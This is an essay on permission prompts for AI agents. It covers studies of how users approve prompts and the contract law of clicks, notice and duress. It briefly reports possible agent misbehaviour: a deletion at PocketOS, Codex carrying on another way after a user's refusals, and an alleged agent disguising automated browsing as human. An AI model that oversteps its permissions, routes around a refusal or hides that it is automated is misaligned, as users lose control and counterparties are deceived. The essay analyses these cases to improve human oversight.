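Long before AI agents, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, used an internet survey of 308 people and a laboratory study to examine whether Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. Later researchers cite the paper for finding that users' attention and comprehension were limited.

The field experiment *Trained to accept?* showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary each reduced the share who consented. The paper's explanation is that people were used to dialogs they had to accept before continuing, probably because of software license agreements, and so accepted anything that looked like one. If that is right, a user's habits from other software affect how she answers an agent's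 first prompt.

Browser warnings are a more encouraging case. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to about 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

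The difference may be partly due to how often each kind of warning was right. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas an SSL warning often meant only that someone had set up a website badly. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome and Firefox users responded very differently to SSL warnings, and Akhawe and Felt attributed much of that gap to design. But it is consistent with their finding that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. An agent's permission prompts are frequent and mostly about harmless actions, so by this reasoning they would probably get little attention.

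People ignored browser warnings much more often in earlier laboratory studies than in this research, which suggests that tests can understate how careful people are. In one laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of the 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Anthropic's testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work. But if real users caught dangerous commands twice as often as the testers did, they would still miss nearly three-quarters of them.

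### Why practitioners approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they deal with permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they look only at particular details, such as the file name, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

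Some people approved requests without much thought because there were so many. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", said one interviewee. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. An interviewee who had worried about permissions at first stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and 33.6% of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Deadlines were another reason. One person who had three hours to deliver something said they read nothing, then tested the result and shipped it if it worked.

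Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which has its own automated review to promote, likewise write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Other reasons for approving quickly were more deliberate. Some interviewees paid less attention because the agent ran in a sandbox where it could do little damage. Many practitioners also said they saved their attention for riskier requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected.

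These practitioners described their own behavior, and they volunteered through professional contacts and social media, so they may have stronger views about permissions than most. Nearly half said they read carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a clearly dangerous command. Although the two groups differ, some practitioners probably overestimate how carefully they read.

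People may also read a prompt and still not understand what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script. The analysis started from cases where something had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are, but it does show that asking users to read more closely would solve only part of the problem.

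Refusing may not achieve what the user wants either. One of the practitioners refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. It may have, since agents are supposed to look for alternatives. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

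They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some systems use a person's past decisions to predict what she would allow in future. If she approved the last hundred requests because she was tired or in a hurry, the system will learn to allow things she never wanted. This is a further reason to read earlier approvals narrowly, as Judge Robbins did in the Arkansas print-shop case. The earlier approvals covered only small, routine steps, and they may not have been decisions at all.

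### A hundred days of prompts

Even a high miss rate does little damage if dangerous prompts are rare enough. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how rare they are, so this example assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user sees 200 a day. After 100 days she has seen 20,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous. If she stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 17 get through. With automated review, which stopped 89%, about two get through.

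The user might do worse than this if she answers all 200 of the day's prompts in one session. Three-quarters of the dangerous prompts would then come after the first 50, when the testers stopped only about 5% of them. If she stops 17% of the dangerous prompts in the first 50 and 5% of those in the rest, about 18 of the 20 get through.

Both results depend on the assumed base rate. If only one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, the user would see two dangerous prompts in the 100 days and probably approve both. The ratio of her misses to the software's doesn't depend on the base rate, but it applies only if the test's results carry over to real work.

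In March, Anthropic reported that its automated review blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' real use. At that rate, it would block about 80 harmless actions and about 18 dangerous ones over the 100 days, so roughly four out of five blocks would be mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But a person who had to investigate every block might soon start allowing the blocked actions without checking them.

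### When quick approval is reasonable

In the same example, a user who read every prompt carefully and never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of them, more than the 97% that Anthropic found. So a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as the test with the dangerous command. A 3% refusal rate isn't reassuring either. It would mean 600 refusals over the 100 days, of which at most 20 could have stopped something dangerous. In the rest, the user presumably wanted something done differently.

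Most agent actions seem to be harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. Many irreversible actions are proper, such as sending a customer an email she is expecting.

It can therefore be rational to approve quickly. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it would take far more effort than it would save. If careful reading takes an extra 15 seconds per prompt, it adds about 83 hours over 20,000 prompts. Even if it caught every dangerous action, the user would spend nearly five hours for each of the 17 she would otherwise have missed. That isn't worth the time if a missed action usually means a lost scratch file that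 she can restore in a minute, but it is if it means a deleted customer database.

Herley's argument is less convincing when the loss falls on someone else. An employee who clicks quickly saves her own time, but her employer or its customers may be harmed by her mistake. The argument is also about averages, and a user could do better by reading only the prompts that matter, as many of the practitioners said they try to do. But this is only possible if the important prompts look different from the others.

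Some users may have shifted their attention from permission prompts to monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still monitor the agent, but in a different way. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Either way, interrupting works best for mistakes that take time to develop, and it would have been little use at PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds.

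Someone who reasonably approves her 150th prompt of the day without reading it still doesn't know what it contained. We might not blame her, but her approval isn't evidence that she understood the action and accepted its risks. A vendor that knows most of its customers behave this way is in a poor position to argue otherwise.

The bookkeeper had answered 41 prompts before the one that mattered. If she was like Anthropic's testers, she had perhaps a 5% to 17% chance of stopping a clearly dangerous request by then, although the testers were doing a different job. Her prompt wasn't clearly dangerous, and she would have learned nothing more by reading it twice. She could have found the problem only by opening the batch and comparing the account numbers with the supplier's records. Her click is therefore good evidence that she was willing to approve a payment run, but very weak evidence that she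 knew about the changed account.

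## When a click counts as agreement

In contract law, people can commit themselves without reading or meaning what they sign. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. A man wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he would sell his farm for $50,000, and later said he was joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer reasonably believed he was serious. So users' clicks on permission prompts may still commit them, despite the evidence that they barely read the prompts.

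Lawyers call this the objective theory of assent. It protects people who rely on what others appear to say, but limits what they may infer. Under § 19(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, conduct counts as assent only if the person means to engage in it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may infer agreement from it. People who click a button usually mean to click it, so the harder question is what they had reason to know the click would convey. Courts have spent more than twenty years working that out for websites.

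### Notice and an act of agreement

In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered whether people who clicked a "Download" button to get a free program had agreed to its license. The page mentioned the license only below the button, where users had to scroll down to see it. They sued Netscape, alleging that the program secretly reported which files they downloaded. Netscape pointed to a clause in the license that required arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. The court let the lawsuit go ahead because Netscape could infer from the click that a user wanted the program, but not that she accepted a license she had no reason to know about.

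The court required the website to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user to do something that unambiguously shows she agrees to them. Later courts turned these requirements into a test. Most of the cases involve arbitration clauses, as *Specht* did. The customer usually admits that she bought or downloaded something but denies that the terms were part of the deal.

How easily a company passes the test depends largely on what it makes the user do. With a "clickwrap", the user ticks a box or clicks a button labeled "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. With a "browsewrap", the terms sit behind a link and the company treats continued use of the site as acceptance, but courts usually reject that as agreement. Most disputes now concern the "sign-in wrap", which falls in between. The user clicks a button that does something else, such as create an account, and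 the company states nearby that clicking it also means accepting the terms.

In *Meyer v. Uber Technologies* (2017), the Second Circuit upheld a sign-in wrap. Meyer had registered for Uber on a phone screen with a button marked "Register". Below the button was a sentence that began "By creating an Uber account, you agree to" and ended with a link to the terms. Meyer said he had never noticed it. The court asked what a reasonably prudent smartphone user would have noticed, and assumed that such a person has used apps before and knows that blue, underlined text is a link. The screen was uncluttered and visible all at once, so the court held that Meyer had agreed to arbitrate, although he never pressed anything marked "I agree".

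By contrast, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found no agreement in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), where the screen was less clear. Two women had visited websites offering gift cards and free samples, and later received telemarketing calls. Each had clicked a large green "Continue" button. A sentence near the button, in gray type that the court called barely legible, began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions". The notice was too hard to see, and it didn't say which act would count as agreeing. The court wrote that clicking a button, "viewed in the abstract, does not signify a user's agreement to anything". The company could have fixed the second problem by writing "By clicking the Continue button, you agree".

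This part of *Berman* matters most for AI agents because it makes the meaning of a click depend on the words on the screen. Two decisions in 2025 showed how strictly the Ninth Circuit would apply it.

### Three screens at ClassPass

In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a monthly subscription to gym and fitness classes from ClassPass. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms, then resumed about a year later. She sued over the new charges, and ClassPass asked for arbitration. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that she had never agreed to arbitrate.

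She had gone through three screens that mentioned the terms. The first asked for her email address. It had a "Continue" button, then a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and below both a small gray sentence saying that clicking either one meant agreeing to the terms. This was the wording *Berman* required, but the majority thought it was in the wrong place, because someone signing up by email would click "Continue" and have no reason to read past the Facebook button.

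The second screen had a field for her name. The notice was now directly above the button, where she was more likely to see it, but it read "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use" and the button was labeled "Continue". Nothing on the page explained that clicking "Continue" meant signing up.

On the third screen she entered her card details. The notice read "I agree to the Terms of Use" but didn't explain which action would signal agreement, and the button was labeled "Redeem now". The screen also had a line about gift cards, so the majority thought a user might believe she was redeeming one. ClassPass argued that anyone who had gone through all three screens would have understood, but the majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one".

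Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought that each screen gave adequate notice and that together they were overwhelming. The first notice was in the same box as the buttons, with blue links, and was at least as clear as one the court had approved a year earlier. By the third screen, Chabolla had given her email address, name and card number, and only had to sign up. Bybee also worried that companies, having designed their pages around the court's earlier rulings, could no longer tell which small difference would make their terms unenforceable. He thought they would probably switch to clickwraps, which might be good policy, but that legislators should make that choice. In May 2025 the panel refused to rehear the case, again by two votes to one, as Melcher, Culp and Grandin report in *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

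Bybee's account of what Chabolla understood is probably the better one. Most people who type a card number into a subscription site assume that some terms apply. But ClassPass had to show that she had agreed to them, and it had full control over the design. It explained what a click would mean on only one page, in a place where many users wouldn't look.

### Two more rulings that are hard to reconcile

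The Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) seven weeks after *Chabolla*. JustAnswer's customers had paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question. Under the company's terms, that payment also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The court found that the notices shown to two of the customers were too inconspicuous. Three others had seen a payment page with a "Connect now" button and a pre-ticked box next to a sentence starting "I agree". The court held that this sentence was inadequate because it didn't say that clicking "Connect now" meant agreeing, and it did not consider whether the customers would have noticed the sentence. The court added that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves.

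JustAnswer argued that the context made the meaning of the click clear. The court replied that context helps decide whether a user had notice of the terms, but can't make up for a missing statement of what her click means.

Judge Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one arguing that the rule it applied was wrong. He thought the Ninth Circuit had come very close to requiring "magic words". Under traditional contract law, agreement depends on what one person could reasonably infer from another's conduct, and nobody has to announce in advance what a nod or a signature will mean. He preferred the Second Circuit's approach in *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023), where the court accepted an "I agree" notice without "By clicking" in front of it.

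The two approaches could lead to different results for permission prompts. If context counts, a court might hold that an experienced user knows what approving a prompt involves, even if the prompt is terse. If the Ninth Circuit's approach carried over, the vendor would have to state in the prompt what approval involves. Nelson is probably right about the history of contract law, but the Ninth Circuit's rule suits software rather well. A user who clicks has only the words on the screen from which to judge how the other side will interpret her click. She can't see the other side's reaction and correct a misunderstanding, as she could if she nodded to someone across a table.

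In April 2026 ClassPass won a similar dispute, *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, in a federal trial court in California. The customer had joined through Facebook in 2019, bought a membership a few days later and reactivated it in 2023. The judge found all three screens clear enough. He found the case different from *Chabolla* partly because the first screen had a bold "Sign up" heading and this customer had created an account.

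Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* is scathing about the ruling. He points out that on the first screen the notice referred to signing up with Facebook while the button said "continue", the sort of mismatch that had counted against ClassPass a year earlier. On the 2023 screen, the notice referred to "the" button when there were two. The opinion didn't cite *Godun*. Goldman complains more broadly that judges keep deciding, without any evidence about users, what a reasonable user would notice.

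That complaint seems fair, but the outcome is less arbitrary than Goldman suggests. The 2019 checkout screen included the words "By clicking the Redeem now button, I agree", which is almost exactly the sentence missing from Chabolla's third screen. Under the Ninth Circuit's own theory, that sentence matters because it tells a customer what her click means, which she would otherwise have to guess.

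### Agreeing to terms that nobody reads

Even a perfectly clear notice only tells people that terms exist. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If people had to know the terms to assent to them, hardly any online contract would have their assent.

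Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a customer who signs a form assents specifically only to the few terms she has bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. She gives "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, provided they aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut the ones she bargained over. On this view, someone who rents a car without reading the form has agreed to return the car with a full tank, but not to forfeit her own car if she is late.

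In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin objects to calling this assent. A person can't agree to give up a right if she doesn't know anyone has asked her to, and Radin thinks using the word for such cases degrades the idea of consent that justifies enforcing contracts. Her political objection is that when a company's form takes away millions of customers' right to sue in court, it replaces rules a legislature made with rules the company prefers.

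Llewellyn could reply that blanket assent doesn't extend to the worst terms, but this protects customers only if courts are willing to call those terms unreasonable. If courts enforce nearly everything, the customer has in effect agreed to anything the company writes, and Radin's description is more accurate.

The American Law Institute faced the same problem in its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, which it began in 2012 and published in 2024. Under section 2, a standard term becomes part of a consumer contract if the consumer agrees to the transaction after reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable chance to review it, even if she never reads it. The section also allows terms that arrive after the purchase, if the business warned her in advance and she can still cancel.

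Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, who drafted the Restatement, don't think notice helps much. They write in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* that mandatory disclosure "does not work" because the texts are long, complex and frequent, and people sensibly spend their time on other things. They defend section 2 mainly as an accurate report of the law. They collected all the decisions they could find on several disputed questions and measured which ones other courts followed. They found that a large and growing majority of courts enforced terms that arrive in the box with a product, although textbooks had described the courts as split.

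Bar-Gill and colleagues also explain cases such as *Chabolla*. Courts used to strike out many arbitration clauses as unfair, until the Supreme Court limited their power to do so. Lower courts then began to find that customers had never agreed to the clauses, and opinions that once discussed fairness began to discuss font sizes and color contrast. Bar-Gill and colleagues expect this to help customers only briefly, because a company can fix its screen cheaply. They also fear it will backfire, since a customer who has had a prominent notice will find it harder to complain later that the term was a surprise. They would rather have courts examine the content of the terms.

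McCoy, who advised on the project, describes strong opposition to this approach in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*. Early drafts distinguished terms that influence many customers' decisions, such as the price, from terms that don't. The drafters wanted courts to police only the second kind, on the theory that competition takes care of the first. State attorneys general and consumer groups objected, and a 2019 meeting ended in a floor fight, with members approving only the definitions. The final text is a compromise that keeps the easy route for adopting standard terms, but under section 4, courts should interpret those terms according to the consumer's reasonable expectations.

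The compromise also brought in an older rule, § 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Under this rule, a term isn't part of the agreement if the party supplying the form has reason to believe that the other party wouldn't have signed had she known the term was there. This is close to Llewellyn's limit on blanket assent, except that it depends on what the supplier had reason to believe about the customer.

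McCoy agrees with the drafters that notice rarely informs anyone. She objects that the final text still relies mainly on notice to bind people, while the protections meant to make up for this are hard to use. A customer has to get to court to argue that a term is unfair or deceptive, and the arbitration clause she never read may keep her out. The drafters acknowledged that the law could have required more active assent to standard terms. McCoy's criticism is strong, since a safeguard that depends on litigation is a poor substitute for assent if few people can litigate.

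### Three clicks by the user of an agent

These cases are about the kind of click that a user of an AI agent, or her employer, makes when signing up with the vendor. If the vendor requires the customer to tick a box marked "I agree" beside a link to its terms, a court will almost certainly treat the terms as part of the contract. A business customer will find it even harder than a consumer to avoid being bound, because the new Restatement covers only consumers and courts generally expect businesses to look after themselves. Some of the terms may still be unenforceable even though the customer agreed to them.

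Suppose a permission prompt reads "Delete 14 files?" and the user clicks "Allow once". She can see from the screen that her click will let the agent delete the files, but the screen has nothing about terms, liability or risk. By the reasoning in *Berman*, her click therefore can't also mean that she accepts legal responsibility for whatever the deletion causes.

A vendor could reasonably reply that its terms explained at sign-up what later approvals would mean. Auctions work this way, since bidders know from the start that raising a paddle is an offer to pay. But if the vendor relies on the sign-up, the user accepted the risk at sign-up or not at all, and her later approvals are just events that the terms refer to. A thousand approvals would be no better evidence than one that she had agreed to bear the losses. The person answering the prompts may also not be the person who signed up, as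 in most companies. And the majority in *Chabolla* declined to combine a notice on one screen with a click on another, even when the same person saw both within a few minutes.

The user agrees to the action that the prompt describes, as a reasonable person who knew what the vendor knows would understand it. A stranger who receives a clear "yes" may assume that the speaker heard the question, but a vendor whose own figures show that users approve nearly everything has less reason to assume that they read the prompt. This argument has limits, since companies know that their customers don't read terms, and courts enforce the terms anyway. It is stronger when the prompt omits a specific fact that the vendor's software has and the user would obviously want to know.

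"Always allow" is the click that most resembles Llewellyn's blanket assent. A user who lets an agent run any Python command has approved that type of action and its ordinary instances. If the agent later runs a Python script that wipes a disk, she has hardly agreed to that, just as a customer who signs a form hasn't agreed to an outrageous clause in it.

Radin's objection is weaker here than against standard forms. The user sets the rule for her own convenience, knows she is giving up the chance to be asked, and can delete the rule if the software lets her. But she doesn't choose how broad the rule is. If the vendor offers only "Allow once" and "Always allow all commands", it has drafted the permission much as a company drafts a form, and the narrower reading seems fairer.

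### When the agent clicks "I agree"

An agent that books travel or buys supplies will often have to accept another company's terms on a page that its user never sees. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, separates several questions that an ordinary checkout settles together. The merchant, the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's vendor may all have terms, so it may be unclear which apply. The act of acceptance could be the user's original instruction, a standing rule or the agent's click. These may be weeks apart, and the terms may change in between. The more the agent chose for itself, the harder it is to say that the user agreed to the result. One of Patel's examples resembles *Godun*, but with no human customer on the page. A household shopping agent buys an equivalent replacement product, and the seller's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

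American law settled part of this before anyone had such agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law in force in every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or looked at the terms. A person dealing with a program can also form a contract by taking a step that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the transaction. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. The federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made by electronic agents nationwide, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

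A user can't get out of a purchase just by showing that she never saw the checkout page. Under the Act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, such as a system that reorders stock when it runs low. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

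Under Section 14, a contract can form in this way, but ordinary contract law determines its terms. The two-part test is awkward to apply here because the notice rules assume a human reader who overlooks small gray type. A language model that works from the underlying text of a page receives the gray sentence in the same form as the headline. A merchant could therefore argue that the agent had excellent notice and that this should count as notice to the user. The law often treats a human agent's knowledge as her principal's because the agent has a duty to pass on what matters. An AI agent has no such legal duty, and if it is only a tool, there is no knowledge to pass on. It would also be odd if a user were bound by a sentence her agent processed when the same sentence would have been too faint to bind her had she visited the page herself.

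Authority is another obstacle for the merchant. Like the lawyer who signed a hospital's arbitration agreement, an agent told to buy a water filter may have no implied authority to accept an arbitration clause on the checkout page. The merchant can answer that it dealt with someone using the customer's account and card, and that it may not have known software was involved. In a November 2025 lawsuit, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet agent disguised automated browsing as human activity, which Perplexity disputed. Users will probably have to pay for what their agents order within their instructions, but unusual terms that came with the order will be easier to challenge.

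Mistakes are a bigger gap. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this rule by contract. If a woman types 100 filters when she wants ten, and the site has no confirmation page, she is protected. But the rule refers to an error made by the individual, so it may not help her if her AI agent enters the 100. And if the site has a confirmation page, the agent will probably click through it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less certain.

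European law reaches similar results in a different way. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that European law treats an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will. The agent's click binds the user only if it falls within the authority she gave the agent, called a mandate, or if the other side could reasonably rely on the appearance of that authority. The site must also follow the usual steps for online contracts, including giving information beforehand and a chance to correct errors. The contract can still be set aside for mistake, fraud or duress.

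The main new idea is a way to prove the agent's mandate. The EU's revised digital identity rules (eIDAS 2) provide for an electronic wallet that can hold verifiable statements about its owner. Rida, a trainee lawyer in Paris, suggests that one of these statements could authorize an agent to spend up to €100 on its user's behalf, and a merchant's system could check it before accepting an order. This would settle disputes about price much better than disputes about the fine print, unless the statement also listed the kinds of terms the agent could accept. Rida also points to the ban on deceptive interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act. That ban applies to online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it may not cover every company that supplies an agent.

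### What the bookkeeper agreed to

The bookkeeper plainly agreed to something when she clicked, since no reasonable observer would have thought she was refusing. The error rule in section 10 wouldn't help her employer against the bank either, because the Act leaves bank payment orders to Article 4A.

But "Run payment batch?" has to be read in context, like "needle" in the biopsy example, and here the context was supplier invoices. The accounts and amounts in the batch were a little like terms behind a link, except that the prompt didn't draw her attention to them. If she gave blanket assent to the details, it covered only the kind one would expect in a supplier payment, not a bank account that a thief had substituted that morning. § 211(3) is about contract terms rather than payment data, but its reasoning applies here. The vendor's software had access to information showing that the account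 had changed, and anyone would expect a bookkeeper to stop if she knew.

The prompt also left out who would bear the loss from a bad payment. If her employer accepted that risk, it did so when it accepted the vendor's terms, and her click did not change that agreement.

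## Approval given under pressure or on a false account

A person can clearly agree to something and still be entitled to undo it. If a robber forces a man at gunpoint to sign over his car, the man knows what he is signing and means to sign it, but he can cancel the transfer. The objective theory of assent gives no reason to protect the robber, because he produced the appearance of agreement himself.

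A contract is usually voidable if someone agreed to it because of threats (duress), abuse of trust (undue influence) or false statements (misrepresentation). These rules apply most directly to a user's agreements with a vendor, a seller or an employer. But tort law puts similar limits on consent, so the contract rules are also a fair guide to when permission for a single action should count.

### What counts as duress

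Under § 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is voidable if the other party made an improper threat that induced the victim to agree and left her no reasonable alternative.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains that whether a threat induced a decision depends on its effect on the actual victim, even if she was unusually timid. But the threat must have contributed substantially to her decision, so a user who would have approved an action anyway can't complain about the pressure.

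Courts used to ask whether a threat had overcome the victim's free will. According to the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals in *Machinery Hauling, Inc. v. Steel of West Virginia* (1989), they have tended to ask instead whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. A buyer who pays extra because a supplier is holding back goods is not under duress if the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. A lawsuit can also be a reasonable alternative if it would help in time.

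Under § 176, some threats are improper even if the resulting bargain is fair, including threats to commit a crime or a tort, to have someone prosecuted, to bring a civil case in bad faith, or to breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes a 1954 case in which a creditor threatened a debtor with prosecution over an unrelated matter unless he agreed to pay. The court held that the agreement was void even if the debtor owed the money.

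Under § 176, other threats are improper only if the exchange is unfair and one of three further conditions is met: carrying out the threat would hurt the victim without much benefit to the person making it, earlier unfair dealing made the threat more effective, or the threat is some other "use of power for illegitimate ends". The last condition gives judges wide discretion. Some states define duress more narrowly. ICLE, which publishes legal guides for Michigan lawyers, reports that recent cases there suggest only illegal conduct can amount to duress.

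The victim can also set the contract aside if the threat came from an outsider, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave value or relied materially on the deal.

The law usually allows a threat to stop doing business with someone. In the West Virginia case, a steel company's customer rejected a shipment as defective. The steel company told its haulier to pay $31,000 for the undelivered loads or lose the steel company's business, which the haulier valued at more than $1 million a year. The court found no duress. The haulier had no continuing contract, so the steel company was free to use another haulier, and the haulier hadn't paid anyway.

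### Two companies with nowhere else to go

In the Alaska Supreme Court case *Totem Marine Tug & Barge, Inc. v. Alyeska Pipeline Service Co.* (1978), Totem, a new shipping company, had agreed to carry pipeline materials from Houston to Alaska for Alyeska. Totem said it had expected to load about 2,000 tons of pipe in three days. It found around 7,000 tons of badly piled pipe, beams and valves, and loading took thirty days. After further delays, partly caused by the tail of a hurricane, Alyeska ended the contract in September 1975.

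Totem sent invoices for between $260,000 and $300,000. An Alyeska official said payment might take a day or six to eight months. Totem's own bills were due within 10 to 30 days, and its vice-president said it would go bankrupt without immediate cash. In November it accepted $97,500, roughly a third of what it had billed, and released Alyeska from all other claims. The following March it sued to undo the release.

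The trial judge ruled for Alyeska without a trial, and the Alaska Supreme Court reversed. If Totem's account was true, Alyeska knew that Totem couldn't wait for its money and deliberately withheld what it admitted owing. Totem could have sued for the full amount, but a lawsuit may be an inadequate remedy if the delay would cause immediate and irreparable loss. The court cited *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a 1971 New York case in which a subcontractor threatened to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract.

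The Alaska court decided only that Totem deserved a trial, not that it was right. Alyeska denied admitting that it owed any particular sum and disputed that Totem was close to bankruptcy. Totem's lawyer had negotiated the settlement, and the court thought Totem would probably need his evidence to win.

Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, was in a similarly weak position in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (UK Supreme Court, 2021). Nearly all its business was selling tickets for the only airline that flew direct between the UK and Pakistan. Several agencies claimed the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, both of which the contract allowed. A week later it offered a new contract that would restore the tickets if the agency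 gave up its claims. According to the court's press summary, the airline had refused to let one of the agency's directors take away a draft to get legal advice.

Nobody disputed that the agency had signed because of the threats and had no reasonable alternative. The agency lost because the judges unanimously held that the airline's threats weren't "illegitimate", English law's equivalent of "improper". English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts and no general rule against using superior bargaining power. Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, thought a lawful threat would rarely amount to duress in business. Courts had found duress when someone threatened to report a crime by the victim or a close relative, or used reprehensible means to manoeuvre the victim into giving up a legal claim.

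Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have set a lower bar. It would have been enough for him if the airline had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable and had not genuinely believed it had a defence to the commission claims, but the trial judge had found that it did believe this.

The two judges also read an earlier case differently. A cigarette supplier delivered goods to the wrong warehouse, where thieves stole them. The supplier honestly but wrongly believed that its customer had to bear the loss, and threatened to withdraw credit unless the customer paid £17,000. The court found no duress. Lord Burrows thought the customer should have won if the supplier had known it wasn't owed the money, but Lord Hodge thought that knowledge alone wouldn't be enough.

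An American court might be more receptive to a claim like the agency's, because § 176 treats a breach of contractual good faith as improper. But the two cases don't conflict, because Alyeska was allegedly withholding money it owed, while the airline was threatening to refuse future business, which it was free to do.

### What makes a threat improper

Lord Burrows explained that it is hard to say which lawful threats should count as duress, since people make many contracts under some pressure from the other side (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers, *Landmark Decision on the Scope of Economic Duress in English Contract Law*, 2021).

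Kostritsky (1989), in *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases*, rejects the traditional view that duress overcomes the victim's will, so that her agreement isn't really her own. A woman who hands over her purse to save her life makes a rational choice, and may be very glad to have that choice. The worse the threat, the more sincerely she agrees. If having limited options were enough to invalidate consent, no contract would be safe, because everyone's options are limited.

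Kiener and Patterson make a similar point with two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In both, a customer tells a nightclub owner to let him into the VIP area or lose $1,000 in profit. In the first, he threatens to stop coming to the club, and in the second, he threatens to spread false rumours about it. The owner is under the same pressure each time, but only the second threat seems to invalidate his consent.

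On the main rival theory, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the victim worse off than some baseline, and an offer otherwise. The choice of baseline can change the result. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slaveholder who regularly whips a slave proposes to stop if the slave works on Sundays. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, since refusing would leave him no worse off than before, but it is a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him.

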